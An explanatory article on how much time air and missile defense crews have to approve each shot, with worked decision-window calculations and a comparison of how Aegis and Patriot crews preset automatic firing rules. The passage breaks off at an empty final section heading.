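# Engagement timelines in air and missile defense and the room left for human approval

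## How an air defense engagement works and where a person can step in

Air and missile defense means finding hostile aircraft, missiles, drones, rockets and shells in flight and destroying them before they arrive. A typical battery has a radar, a control station where a small crew monitors the radar display, and several launchers or guns. A warship carries the same parts in one hull. For decades, computers have done much of the work between detecting a target and firing at it. Patriot, the U.S. Army's truck-mounted missile system, entered service in January 1984 with a mode that let it fire without a human order. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Army air defense systems for more than 35 years, recounts that history in *Patriot Wars*.

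A crew can fail by letting a weapon through or by friendly fire, which is a mistaken attack on its own or allied forces. Having a person approve each shot lowers the risk of friendly fire but takes time, and a fast weapon may leave only a few seconds. So some systems fire by themselves unless somebody stops them. The question throughout is whether lack of time forces that arrangement, or whether somebody chose it for another reason, such as doctrine, a shortage of operators, or the expectation of a raid too big to handle one target at a time.

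### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the sequence from detecting one target to firing at it and checking the result. *U.S. Army Air and Missile Defense Operations* (U.S. Army, 2020) divides it into six stages: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. Other services use different names for much the same steps. Suppose a single cruise missile is flying toward an airfield and a Patriot battery is in its path.

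The radar sends out pulses, and software picks the echo of a moving object out of the clutter. People add little at this stage; they influence detection mainly beforehand, when they decide where to put the radar and which way to point it. Patriot's radar covers only a sector, while a cruise missile can take an indirect route and arrive from any side, so a poor choice of sector can leave the missile undetected.

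The system combines a series of radar echoes, each giving a position, into a track, which is its running estimate of the object's position, speed and heading. The computer uses the track to work out what kind of object it is probably dealing with, here a cruise missile. The U.S. Army calls this step classification. A person can doubt the label, which matters because Patriot's algorithms are, in Hawley's description, "brittle", meaning they handle clear cases well and ambiguous ones unreliably. Patriot also works in the lower, more crowded part of the sky, where ambiguous cases are common.

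Identification means determining whether the object is friendly or hostile. Classifying an aircraft by type may not settle this, since both sides in a war sometimes fly the same one. A common tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the defender's equipment sends a coded radio query to an aircraft, and a correct reply from the aircraft's transponder marks it as friendly. An aircraft that doesn't reply might be an enemy, or an ally with a broken transponder or the wrong code loaded. Even so, the U.S. Army lists the lack of a proper friendly code among the conditions under which commanders may declare an aircraft hostile.

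Crews may also see the aircraft or recognize it from its electronic emissions. They can go by procedure as well, since an aircraft that keeps to an agreed corridor, height and time is probably the one on the flight schedule. A person can add the most here, because the useful fact is often one that the radar cannot supply, such as that a damaged friendly jet is coming home early by the wrong route. Ballistic missiles are much easier to identify because nothing else follows such a path, so the U.S. Army bases its rules for shooting at them on trajectory.

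Next the computer projects the track forward to estimate what the missile is aimed at, and where and when it will hit. It then pairs the missile with a launcher for an interceptor, which is whatever the defender sends up to destroy the incoming weapon, and with a guiding radar if the interceptor needs one. The intercept has to happen outside the keep-out distance, the closest point to the airfield at which an intercept is still useful. People influence this step by ranking the places worth defending beforehand, and they can overrule the pairing, for instance to save scarce interceptors.

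They also determine how many shots to take. The U.S. Army gives, as an example of a design goal, letting fewer than 10 percent of attackers through. If each interceptor has an independent 70 percent chance of a hit, an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting past one shot and a 9 percent chance of getting past two. A crew can fire both almost at once, which is called a salvo, or fire one, look at the result, and fire again only after a miss, which is called shoot-look-shoot. Shoot-look-shoot gives the same 9 percent chance but uses 1.3 interceptors on average instead of 2. However, it takes time to look and for a second interceptor to reach the target, so when time is short, the crew skips the look between shots.

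The decision to fire comes next and must fit within the decision window, the time left after allowing for detection, tracking, launch and the interceptor's flight. Depending on the mode, the system either waits for an operator to authorize firing or fires unless the operator stops it.

A person may still be able to intervene after launch. Patriot's radar supports its interceptor in flight, and Hawley notes that an operator can abort the missile on its way to the target. Stinger, a small heat-seeking missile, guides itself after launch, and the gunner cannot abort it. An interceptor that averages one kilometer a second reaches a target 20 kilometers away in 20 seconds, and in that time somebody has to notice the mistake, be sure enough of it, and abort. If the target turns out to be hostile after an abort, there may be no time for another shot.

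Different orders stop different parts of an engagement. "Hold fire" stops the shooting and, if technically possible, any interceptors already in flight. "Cease fire" halts the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Engage hold" keeps the system from firing automatically at one particular target while it stays in automatic mode. According to the U.S. Army, this order exists only for Patriot and for THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot.

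The last step is assessment. The sensors show whether the target is still flying, and the crew or the computer decides whether to shoot again.

### Who may order the shot

The operator at the console does not necessarily have engagement authority, which is the right to fire. That authority belongs to the joint force commander, who can delegate it, and a crew receives it only under set conditions. An area air defense commander, usually the head of the air component, writes the rules of engagement for air defense, which are directives on when forces may open fire and within what limits. Under any such rules, units keep the right to defend themselves.

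Day to day, the most important of these rules is the weapons control status, which has three settings. Under *weapons hold*, units fire only in self-defense or on a direct order. Under *weapons tight*, the normal setting, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. If an aircraft doesn't answer IFF and nothing else is known about it, a crew under weapons free may shoot it down, but a crew under weapons tight may not unless, under the local criteria, the lack of a reply is enough to identify it as hostile. Commanders can set the status separately for different weapons, volumes of airspace and kinds of aircraft.

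Control over each shot can also be tight or loose. In centralized control, the battery asks a higher headquarters for permission every time. In decentralized control, the headquarters watches and steps in only when it sees a problem, such as two batteries about to fire at the same target. This is already a kind of veto, with one person overruling another. The U.S. Army has a third mode, misleadingly called "autonomous operations", in which a unit has lost contact with headquarters and its commander decides alone. The name does not refer to how automatic the weapon is.

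Patriot crews normally receive orders to fire at aircraft from higher headquarters, by voice or data link. Units that face small drones and rockets cannot wait that long, so commanders delegate the decision to the lowest level the rules allow. The U.S. Army's manual on short-range air defense (2022) places engagement decisions with the individual crew. Time pressure has taken the decision away from senior officers in these cases, but a person still makes it. Claims that there was "no time for approval" can therefore mean that there was no time to ask headquarters, even if someone in the unit had time to decide.

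### Two firing arrangements, and a system nobody can stop

The easiest way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the operator does nothing.

With **operator-approved firing**, the system finds the target and proposes a shot, but doesn't fire until a person authorizes it. Patriot crews call this semi-automatic mode, and it is also commonly called "human in the loop" or "semi-autonomous". With **automatic firing with veto**, the system fires without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can stop it if there is time. This is Patriot's automatic mode, also called "human on the loop".

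Hawley reserves the word "autonomy" for systems that people can neither guide nor stop. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines the term more broadly. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition applies whether or not an operator can veto an engagement, and the directive calls systems with a veto "operator-supervised". People can therefore disagree about whether Patriot's automatic mode is "autonomous" while agreeing about what it does.

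People routinely use these terms interchangeably, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026. The official wording may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive. The categories in the 2023 version depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A very simple machine can therefore be autonomous, while a homing missile that finds its own way to a target counts as semi-autonomous so long as a person picked the target.

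An operator's ability to veto a shot depends on having enough time as much as on having the right equipment. If a computer fires two seconds after it classifies a track, and the operator needs five seconds to understand the display, the stop button can't prevent that shot, though it may prevent the next one. The Department of Defense accounts for this by requiring that operators of a supervised system be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". But if the target might be a friendly aircraft, even the first defensive missile can cause unacceptable damage.

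### Forced by time, or chosen

Patriot shows why the reason for leaving out a human decision has to be established case by case. Hawley considers engagements with ballistic missiles too complex and too short for a person to approve each step, so the automatic mode looks necessary against missiles, but not against aircraft. Early studies that he worked on suggested that the mode was unsuitable for aircraft, and when Patriot entered service, the guidance for crews was not to use it. The Army came to rely on it anyway after the 1991 Gulf War.

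His argument about ballistic missiles is incomplete, because "too complex" and "too short" are different problems. More operators or a better display might help with complexity, but they wouldn't lengthen a missile's flight. The Department of Defense pairs similar problems when it exempts supervised systems from a special senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". In a saturation attack, there are more simultaneous targets than the defense can process or shoot at, which can use up a crew's attention even when each target alone would leave plenty of time.

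The natural place to start is with how long the weapons are in the air. The ranges of rockets and missiles below, and the heights and speeds of drones, come mostly from the two Army manuals. The flight times are arithmetic. For drones, cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons they are distance divided by speed. For anything that coasts like a thrown stone, a launch at 45 degrees without air resistance gives a flight time of

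$$t = \sqrt{2R/g}$$

where $R$ is the range and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. A range of 40 kilometers gives 90 seconds. Beyond several hundred kilometers the curve of the Earth adds noticeably to the time, and the table allows for it by using the path that needs the least energy.

| Threat | Typical speed | Typical altitude | Total flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
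| Mortar bombs, shells and smaller rockets (5–40 km) | A few hundred m/s | Peak of 1–10 km | 30–90 seconds |
| Large-caliber rockets (40–300 km) | 0.6–1.7 km/s | Peak of 10–75 km | 1.5–4 minutes |
| Short-range ballistic missiles (300–1,000 km) | 1.7–3 km/s | Peak of 75–240 km | 4–8 minutes |
| Medium-range ballistic missiles (1,000–3,000 km) | 3–5 km/s | Peak of 240–650 km | 8–15 minutes |
| Intermediate-range ballistic missiles (3,000–5,500 km) | 5–6 km/s | Peak of 650–1,040 km | 15–22 minutes |
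| Intercontinental ballistic missiles (10,000 km) | About 7 km/s | Peak of about 1,300 km | About 32 minutes |
| Hypersonic weapons | Mach 5 or more, at least 1.5 km/s | Below 30 km for cruise missiles; glide vehicles can fly higher | Up to 11 minutes per 1,000 km |
| Cruise missiles, including sea-skimming ones (30–3,000 km) | About 270 m/s; some are supersonic | Often below 50 m | 2 minutes to 3 hours at subsonic speed |
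| Smallest drones (Group 1) | Under 185 km/h | Below 370 m | At least 3 minutes per 10 km |
| Larger tactical drones (Groups 2 and 3) | Under 460 km/h | Below 5.5 km | At least 2 hours per 1,000 km |

These figures are rough because air resistance slows shells and rockets, a ballistic missile takes time to get up to speed, and an attacker whose missile has more power than it needs to reach the target can fire it on a flatter, quicker path.

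A missile's flight time is an upper limit on the time a crew has to decide, and sometimes a very loose one. A cruise missile may fly for three hours, but if it stays at 50 meters, a radar on a ten-meter mast can detect it only for roughly the last 40 kilometers, which it covers in about two and a half minutes. A ballistic missile with a flight of eight minutes climbs high above the horizon, where distant radars and satellites can pick it up early, so the crew defending against it can easily have more time to decide than the crew facing the slower cruise missile.

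## Working out how many seconds are left for a decision

A crew's time to decide starts when its radar first detects the incoming missile. The time available is easiest to calculate when the missile flies straight at its target and the radar and launcher are both located there.

Let $R_0$ be the missile's distance at first detection and $v_t$ its speed. The crew has to destroy it no closer than the keep-out distance $R_k$, so the last useful intercept comes $(R_0 - R_k)/v_t$ seconds after detection. An interceptor with an average speed of $v_i$ needs $R_k/v_i$ seconds to get out to that point and has to leave that much earlier. Two delays also come off. The system needs $t_{track}$ to build a track steady enough to shoot at, and $t_{launch}$ passes between the order to fire and the interceptor leaving the launcher. What remains is the decision window:

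$$T = \frac{R_0 - R_k}{v_t} - \frac{R_k}{v_i} - t_{track} - t_{launch}$$

Everything people do between getting a track and ordering the shot has to fit into $T$, including identifying the object and, if the rules require it, asking headquarters. If $T$ is negative, no shot arrives in time, whether a person or a machine decides. If $T$ is positive but shorter than the time a person needs to understand the display, there is physically no time for human approval.

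### The radar horizon

Against a low-flying missile, $R_0$ depends mostly on the curve of the Earth. From a height $h$, a straight line touches the surface of a sphere of radius $R$ at a distance of about $\sqrt{2Rh}$. Air bends radar waves slightly downward, so engineers usually pretend that the Earth's radius is a third larger than it is, about 8,500 kilometers. With heights in meters and distance in kilometers, the expression becomes $4.12\sqrt{h}$. The radar and the missile each have a horizon of this kind, and adding the two gives the greatest distance at which the radar can detect the missile:

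$$d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

Because of the square roots, a mast four times as high only doubles the radar's share of the distance. An attacker gains a lot by flying the missile lower, since dropping from 50 meters to 10 cuts the missile's share from 29 kilometers to 13.

### An example with round numbers

The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular system. A land-attack cruise missile flies at 50 meters and 240 meters per second toward a radar 15 meters above the ground. The keep-out distance is 5 kilometers, the interceptor averages 700 meters per second, and the system takes 10 seconds to track and 3 to launch. The horizon formula gives a detection distance of about 45 kilometers, so

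$$T = \frac{40{,}000}{240} - \frac{5{,}000}{700} - 10 - 3 \approx 147 \text{ seconds.}$$

That is plenty of time to press a button, but perhaps not to identify the object. In *National Cruise Missile Defense* (2021), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for the U.S. Congress, noted that defenders would have to positively identify a target before shooting because many civilian aircraft fly in U.S. airspace. CBO expected any delay in identification to be a serious problem because so little time is available.

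Doubling the missile's speed to 480 meters per second cuts the window by more than half, to 63 seconds, because the 20 seconds for tracking, launch and the interceptor's flight stay the same.

### What a second shot costs

A crew that uses all 147 seconds gets one try. To keep the option of shoot-look-shoot, it has to fire the first interceptor earlier. Working backward from the last useful intercept shows how much earlier.

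The second interceptor still has to leave 7 seconds before the missile reaches the 5-kilometer line. Suppose that it takes another 8 seconds to see that the first one missed and to launch again. The missile covers 3.6 kilometers in those 15 seconds, so the first intercept has to happen at least 8.6 kilometers out, and the first interceptor needs 12 seconds to get there. Reserving the second shot therefore costs the 8 seconds plus the 12, and the window falls to about 126 seconds. With $t_a$ for the time to assess and relaunch, and $R_1$ for the distance of the first intercept:

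$$R_1 = R_k + v_t\left(\frac{R_k}{v_i} + t_a\right), \qquad T_2 = T - t_a - \frac{R_1}{v_i}$$

Repeating the step leaves the crew 99 seconds to decide if it wants to keep three tries, 62 seconds for four and 13 for five. There isn't enough time for a sixth. Each extra try takes more time away from the decision than the one before, because the first interceptor has to fly farther out, to 29 kilometers for five tries.

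In this example, the defense gets all five tries if a person approves the first shot within 13 seconds, and four if approval takes a full minute. If each interceptor has an independent 70 percent chance of a hit, losing that try raises the missile's chance of getting through from 0.24 percent to 0.81 percent. That seems a modest increase in risk to accept for a check on whether the target is an airliner.

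These figures assume that later shots need no new approval. If a person must also approve the second shot, each second spent on that approval leaves about 1.3 fewer seconds for the first decision, because it also moves the first intercept 240 meters farther out. A ten-second second approval would reduce the time for the first decision from 126 seconds to 113.

In *Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, Atkinson and Kress list drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles among the long-range threats that may allow several engagements. In *Shoot-Shoot-Look for an Air Defense System*, Pryluk, Shima and Golan developed an algorithm for cases with no time to look between shots, so that two rounds of interceptors are fired before the results are checked. Much of the difficulty is deciding where to send the second round before anyone knows which targets the first has missed.

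### Which terms a defender can buy

The attacker chooses the missile's speed and height. The defender can change most of the other factors, though some affect the time left for a decision far more than others. Each row below changes one factor in the example and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | Window for a single shot |
|---|---|
| None | 147 s |
| Interceptor twice as fast | 150 s |
| Tracking in 5 seconds instead of 10 | 152 s |
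| Keep-out distance of 2 km instead of 5 | 163 s |
| Radar at 60 m instead of 15 | 213 s |
| A second radar 30 km closer to the attacker, sharing its track | 272 s |

A faster interceptor barely helps here because it has only 5 kilometers to fly. Speed matters much more when the battery has to protect a wide area. With a keep-out distance of 30 kilometers and the original radar, the window is under 7 seconds, and doubling the interceptor's speed raises it to 28 seconds. With the same missile and radar, a crew can have ample time or almost none, depending on how large an area the battery must protect.

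A smaller keep-out distance costs no money, but interceptors have a minimum range, and the wreckage of a missile hit at 2 kilometers may still land on the people below.

Detecting the missile earlier gains the most time. CBO concluded that radar range matters most in cruise missile defense and that this range depends mainly on the radar's height. Breaking Defense's *Costs Of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021) gives the number of radars CBO thought were needed for an unbroken perimeter around the contiguous United States, against a missile flying at 300 feet (91 meters). The distances and times in the table are calculated from the horizon formula, again for a missile traveling at 240 meters per second.

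| Radar on | Height | Horizon | Missile's flight time from there | Needed for the perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground sites | 213 m | 100 km | 7 minutes | 150 sites |
| Tethered balloons | 3 km | 267 km | 19 minutes | 50 sites, 75 balloons |
| Airliner-sized aircraft | 9 km | 433 km | 30 minutes | 31 orbits, 124 aircraft |
| High-altitude drones | 18 km | 597 km | 41 minutes | 23 orbits, 64 aircraft |

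The flight times are upper limits, since a radar may not be powerful enough to detect a small missile at its horizon. CBO also considered satellites and estimated that 78 would be needed. Its cheapest nationwide defenses, including interceptors and fighter aircraft, would cost between $75 billion and $180 billion over 20 years. Defenders can therefore buy more time to decide, but few would pay that much to cover a whole country. Covering only a few important places would cost less.

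Raised sensors also have problems. A speaker at CSIS's *Homeland Cruise Missile Defense* panel recalled JLENS, an experimental radar balloon near Washington designed for this task. It broke its tether in October 2015 and drifted into Pennsylvania.

Warning can come much earlier than a track good enough to shoot at. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has proposed radars that bounce signals off the ionosphere and reach thousands of kilometers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, these could give hours of warning, though without a detailed picture of the threat. A crew couldn't guide an interceptor with that, so it doesn't change $R_0$. But it would let people start on the decision before the window opens, for example by checking flight plans and getting permission to fire.

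### Firing beyond the horizon at Mountain Top

In January and February 1996, the U.S. Navy tested whether a ship could shoot down a low-flying target that its own radar couldn't detect. Zinger and Krill's *Mountain Top* describes the test, held on and around the Hawaiian island of Kauai. The Navy envisioned carrying the extra radar on an aircraft, but the available equipment was too heavy to fly, so engineers put it on a mountain, 3,800 feet (about 1,160 meters) above the sea. By the horizon formula, a radar at that height can reach the surface of the water 140 kilometers away, compared with 16 kilometers from a 15-meter mast.

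In each firing, a target drone flew 80 nautical miles out to sea, turned back and descended. A search radar on the mountain detected it, and a data link sent the measurements to the cruiser USS *Lake Erie*. When the ship ordered the engagement, a more precise radar on the mountain locked on to the drone. The ship launched a Standard Missile-2, a medium-range naval interceptor, and steered it using data from the mountain. In the final stretch, a radar on the mountain illuminated the drone and the interceptor homed in on the reflection.

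The Navy fired at three drones on different approach paths and hit all three well beyond the cruiser's horizon, which nobody had done before against a low-flying target. Zinger and Krill put the range at many times what the cruiser could have reached alone.

The third firing is the most relevant to human approval. The ship ordered the engagement, but the precise radar failed to lock on because reflections from the sea were canceling out the drone's echo at that distance. The system alerted the operator, who ordered the engagement again. By then the drone had moved past that distance, and the interceptor hit it. There was time for a failed order, a warning and a second order from a person before the drone came within range of a ship relying on its own radar.

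Later in the same series, the cruiser USS *Anzio* intercepted two drones using radar data from the *Lake Erie*. Those drones flew higher for safety reasons, so the intercepts are evidence that ships can share tracks, but not that they can hit targets below their own radar horizon.

Mountain Top is strong evidence that a ship's own horizon doesn't have to limit its decision window, but much weaker evidence about how people would use the extra time. The crews knew that the drones were targets and roughly when to expect them, and Zinger and Krill don't report how long anyone took to decide. They also describe the benefit as time for additional engagements, not time for approval. A navy that gains a longer window can use it for either, and if it uses all of it for extra shots, the lack of time for approval is partly its own choice.

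### Where the formula goes wrong

The radar horizon is the best case for detection range. Hills and trees can hide a missile that is above the horizon, and a missile designed to reflect little radar energy may come much closer before the radar detects it. If detection in the example happens at 25 kilometers instead of 45, the time left for a decision drops from 147 seconds to 63.

The distance at which a radar detects a missile is also a matter of probability. In *Digital Array Radar for Ballistic Missile Defense and Counter-Stealth Systems*, Bacchus, Barford and colleagues (2006) studied a long-range ship radar meant, among other things, to give crews more time to decide. They calculated that an existing type of naval radar would have a 50 percent chance of detecting a ballistic missile at 748 kilometers, and they wanted 90 percent from the new one. Anyone who quotes a decision window has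 therefore chosen a detection probability, often without saying so.

The interceptor's speed isn't constant either. Huising (2024), in *Kinematic Analysis of the Standard Missile-2 Block IIIA Surface-to-Air Missile*, modeled one version of the interceptor from public information. Its motor burns out after 16 seconds, at a speed he estimates at up to Mach 3.8, and the missile then coasts and generally slows down. So $v_i$ should be lower for a distant intercept than for one just after burnout. His maps of the area a ship can defend assume that the ship tracks and engages a threat the instant it crosses the horizon, with no time for a decision. A ship whose crew approves each shot would therefore defend a somewhat smaller area.

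Targets that fly past the battery toward something else require a different calculation. Timenes (1964), in *The Firepower of a Surface-to-Air Missile System Against Crossing Raids*, showed that a standard formula for the number of shoot-look-shoot salvos was exact only for a direct approach. The distance to a crossing target shrinks quickly at first, then more slowly, and then grows again, so the interceptor's flight time doesn't change at a steady rate. He instead plotted the target's distance against time, drew each interceptor's flight as a straight line on the same graph, and counted the points where the lines met the curve.

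If the missile in the example passes 30 kilometers to one side, and the crew has to hit it before it passes its closest point, the window is about 84 seconds. The window could be longer if the missile's target is farther along its path and the interceptor can still catch up.

A weaving missile takes longer to arrive, which adds time, but weaving also makes it harder to predict where the interceptor should meet it. A late turn may reveal the missile's real target only after most of the decision time has passed. The formula covers only one missile, and if ten arrive together, the crew has the same 147 seconds for all of them.

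## How crews set automatic firing in advance on Aegis and Patriot

A crew can save some of those seconds by making part of the decision before the attack. The crew sets conditions for which targets the system may shoot at, and the computer fires, or prepares the shot, when a track meets them. The amount of human judgment in such a shot depends on who set the conditions, how long ago, and how well they suit the weapon's current location.

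Aegis, the U.S. Navy's ship combat system, and the Army's Patriot differ greatly in how their crews set automatic firing in advance. The two systems date from the same period. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, recounts that the Department of Defense considered combining the two projects in the late 1960s but decided that complete commonality wasn't practical. The technology of the time therefore can't fully explain why one system gives its crew so much more to set than the other.

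### The four settings on Aegis

Aegis connects a ship's radar to its weapons through a computer called Command and Decision. The Navy first fielded Aegis in 1983 and has since put it on more than 80 warships. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes four settings, which he watched sailors demonstrate on simulators at the Navy's Aegis training center in Virginia.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person has to do |
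|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target | Direct the engagement and order the shot |
| Semi-Auto | Also works out part of the firing solution, meaning when and where to send the interceptor | Decide to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Carries out the whole engagement, including firing | Nothing, but can stop it |

Despite its name, Auto SM requires an operator to approve firing. Auto-Special is the only setting that fires automatically unless an operator vetoes it. A ship can use several settings at once, such as Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles.

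In the demonstration, the sailors took less than a minute to fire in manual, less than half that time in Semi-Auto, and only a few heartbeats, by Scharre's count, in Auto-Special. Even the manual shot would fit easily into the 147 seconds of the cruise missile example. But the sailors already knew that the simulated track was a target, so these times cover the firing procedure and very little of the work of identifying a target.

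Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the center, told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two missiles. He said crews have Auto-Special because only ten or twelve people are on watch. They may be controlling fighters, fighting off patrol boats and launching a helicopter when cruise missiles arrive from several directions, and they can miss one.

Montgomery, a Navy commander, bases the case for automatic firing on speed. She imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea that needs an operator's permission to fire and has less than five seconds left when the alarm sounds. Supersonic sea-skimming missiles make this scenario a serious possibility.

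### Who writes the rules and who turns them on

The conditions for automatic action are written as "if-then" rules called doctrine statements. Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, uses "doctrine" to mean the rules that define how a combat system responds to sensor data, rather than the usual sense of a military's general guidance on how to fight. Some of these rules define what evidence is enough to identify a track. The system then checks the track's identity, type and motion against other rules to determine whether to engage.

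Montgomery, drawing on a 1987 article by John Gersh, lists the properties that a statement can test:

- position, including range, bearing and altitude
- motion, including speed, course, whether the object is approaching, and how close it will pass
- the identity assigned to the track, and its IFF response
- whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water

Galluch explained that a ship's officers and senior enlisted specialists start writing the statements months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region and its likely threats. The captain approves them. The crew keeps one group of statements for situations with time to evaluate each threat and another group, which it can activate with a single button, for saturation attacks.

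Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, but the captain can delegate that authority in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's combat center on the captain's behalf. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months in the Persian Gulf with no doctrine active, as long as it was tested and ready.

The Fire Inhibit Switch is a separate hardware control. Unless someone inserts a key and turns it to green, no voltage can reach the missiles, whatever commands the software sends. When the crew arrives in a region, it leaves the switch on red, activates the doctrine and checks whether ordinary traffic would have triggered a shot.

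### What one rule could let through

The following rule is illustrative, but it uses the kinds of condition that Montgomery lists. The computer fires at any air track that meets all of them:

- It is within 20 kilometers of the ship.
- It is flying faster than 200 meters per second and below 1,000 meters.
- Its course will take it within 2 kilometers of the ship.
- It comes from the sector facing the enemy coast.
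- It has given no friendly IFF reply, and nobody has marked it as friendly.

The cruise missile from the earlier example, flying at 240 meters per second and an altitude of 50 meters, meets every condition. The rule normally excludes airliners, even if their transponders fail. They cruise at about the same speed as the missile but some 10 kilometers up, and by the time they descend below 1,000 meters to land, they have slowed to well under 200 meters per second.

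Suppose a friendly fighter with a damaged transponder is returning from a strike at 250 meters per second and an altitude of 300 meters. It approaches from the direction of the enemy coast and passes close to the ship on its way to a nearby aircraft carrier. It also meets every condition for automatic firing. Somebody aboard the ship may have heard the pilot report the damage by radio, but the system will still fire unless the crew marks the track as friendly or stops the shot.

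Widening the rule to catch other weapons brings in other aircraft:

| Change to the rule | Weapon the crew wants to catch | Aircraft it could also let through |
|---|---|---|
| No upper limit on altitude | A missile that dives from high up | An airliner cruising over the ship |
| Minimum speed of 40 m/s | A propeller-driven attack drone | Helicopters, light aircraft, and airliners using a nearby airport |
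| All directions | A cruise missile taking an indirect route | A friendly jet flying low and fast from any side |

If the crew wrote the last condition to accept only the secret military code as friendly, a working transponder would not protect the airliner, because civilian transponders don't send that code.

Automatic firing is hardest to set up correctly near land. In *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (1993), Ousborne argued that crews there should tailor their systems with preset doctrine rather than try to react in real time, because warning is short and the rules of engagement are complex. He also noted that those waters have dense commercial air traffic.

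The range limit in the example gives the crew a chance to correct a mistake. With the radar and interceptor used earlier, the missile takes 94 seconds to reach the 20-kilometer line after the system has a track. During that time the crew can fire by hand or mark the track as friendly, and the computer shoots only if they have done neither. The fighter flies higher, so the radar could detect it about 87 kilometers away, which leaves the crew more than four minutes.

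The defense gets five shots at a real missile if it fires as soon as it has a track, but only three if it waits until the missile crosses the range limit. If each shot has a 70 percent chance of hitting, waiting raises the missile's chance of getting through from 0.24 percent to 2.7 percent. The captain chooses between these risks when setting the range limit.

Crews can't correct for a wrong track by choosing different limits. Montgomery points out that atmospheric conditions and coastal clutter can make a radar show objects that don't exist, and a false track can meet all the criteria for automatic firing.

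### Patriot's inheritance from Safeguard

Patriot crews have much less to set. According to Hawley, Patriot's semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the Army missile system that came before it. Automatic mode was so much more automated that he asked an engineer at the main contractor where its logic had come from. The engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard, the first operational U.S. system against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s.

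Once someone authorized Safeguard to begin, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Little there could be confused with a warhead except decoys and debris, and people would have tolerated a very high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot used the same logic but had to operate among friendly aircraft.

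Patriot could not shoot at ballistic missiles until the Army began upgrading it in 1988. For its first four years, it had an automatic mode derived from missile defense but could use it only against aircraft and similar targets. The mode was too brittle for those targets, which is why the early guidance was not to use it. Hawley says the Army kept the mode because it was available and might prove useful in a Cold War emergency.

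His main criticism is that automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few "decision leverage points" where an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs. Scharre writes that Patriot crews in 2003 had a handful of modes, with rules that engineers had fixed years earlier. The crews could not rewrite those rules if they were worried about returning fighters, whereas an Aegis captain could narrow the sector or lower the range limit.

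A crew can stop a mistaken engagement by aborting the interceptor or putting an engage hold on the track, but only if someone notices the mistake in time. After the first of two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, commanders who wanted time to check targets before firing put whole launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, which suggests they had no better way to slow it down.

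Hawley doesn't want to abolish the mode. He thinks operators who supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed in a raid of many ballistic missiles.

### Whether a rule counts as judgment

Galluch sees a doctrine statement as the captain's own decision, made in advance. He told Scharre the aim is that "there is a conscious decision to fire a weapon", even in Auto-Special. Scharre largely agrees about Aegis, but says Patriot's automation reflected the intentions of its designers and testers.

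Commanders already authorize firing in advance when they declare weapons free, which lets crews shoot at aircraft the commander has never seen. The people writing an automatic firing rule have months, intelligence reports and colleagues to check their work, which an operator with a missile 90 seconds away does not. Galluch also had 18 years of experience when he took command of a destroyer. A rule isn't affected by stress, and Scharre thinks that well-written doctrine would not have fired on the Iranian airliner that an Aegis cruiser shot down on its captain's order in 1988.

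The objection to setting rules in advance is that their author can't foresee the particular case in which they will be applied. Testing doctrine with the weapons disabled shows how it responds to peacetime traffic, as Scharre acknowledges, but wartime traffic is different and an enemy will look for gaps. Hawley told him that however good the training, "what nails you is the unexpected and the surprises". Even when a captain foresees a case, the system may not allow a rule for it, because rules can only test properties that the designers built in. For example, a captain might foresee a damaged fighter reporting by radio but have no way to make that report a condition in a rule.

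Several rules together can also have effects that nobody intended. Montgomery reports that Aegis operators distrusted the automatic setting partly because they didn't understand how the rules interact. Galluch said that crews test the rules for overlaps. Montgomery relied on a few interviews and Galluch on his own command, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the U.S. AI policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. This describes Patriot in 2003 well but is less true of Aegis, where a captain can change the rules during a deployment, though not which properties the rules test.

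The fighter example suggests a way to separate the two positions. If the captain considered friendly jets with dead transponders and accepted the risk, shooting one down follows from a human judgment, possibly a bad one. If nobody thought of it, no person judged that kind of case, even though the captain signed the doctrine. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the human-in-the-loop requirement people often cite doesn't exist, so U.S. policy doesn't settle the matter by requiring approval of each shot.

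Whether the crew approves each shot also depends on how long the rule stays active. In the Auto-Special demonstration, the key stayed on red until the track appeared and Galluch ordered it turned to green. Turning the key was then practically the same as approving the shot, and Montgomery likewise says that the switch turns Aegis back into a human-in-the-loop system. But in a saturation attack, the situation for which the Navy has Auto-Special, the key would have to stay on green while track after track came in, so the crew would no longer use it to approve each shot separately.

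### What newer command software changes

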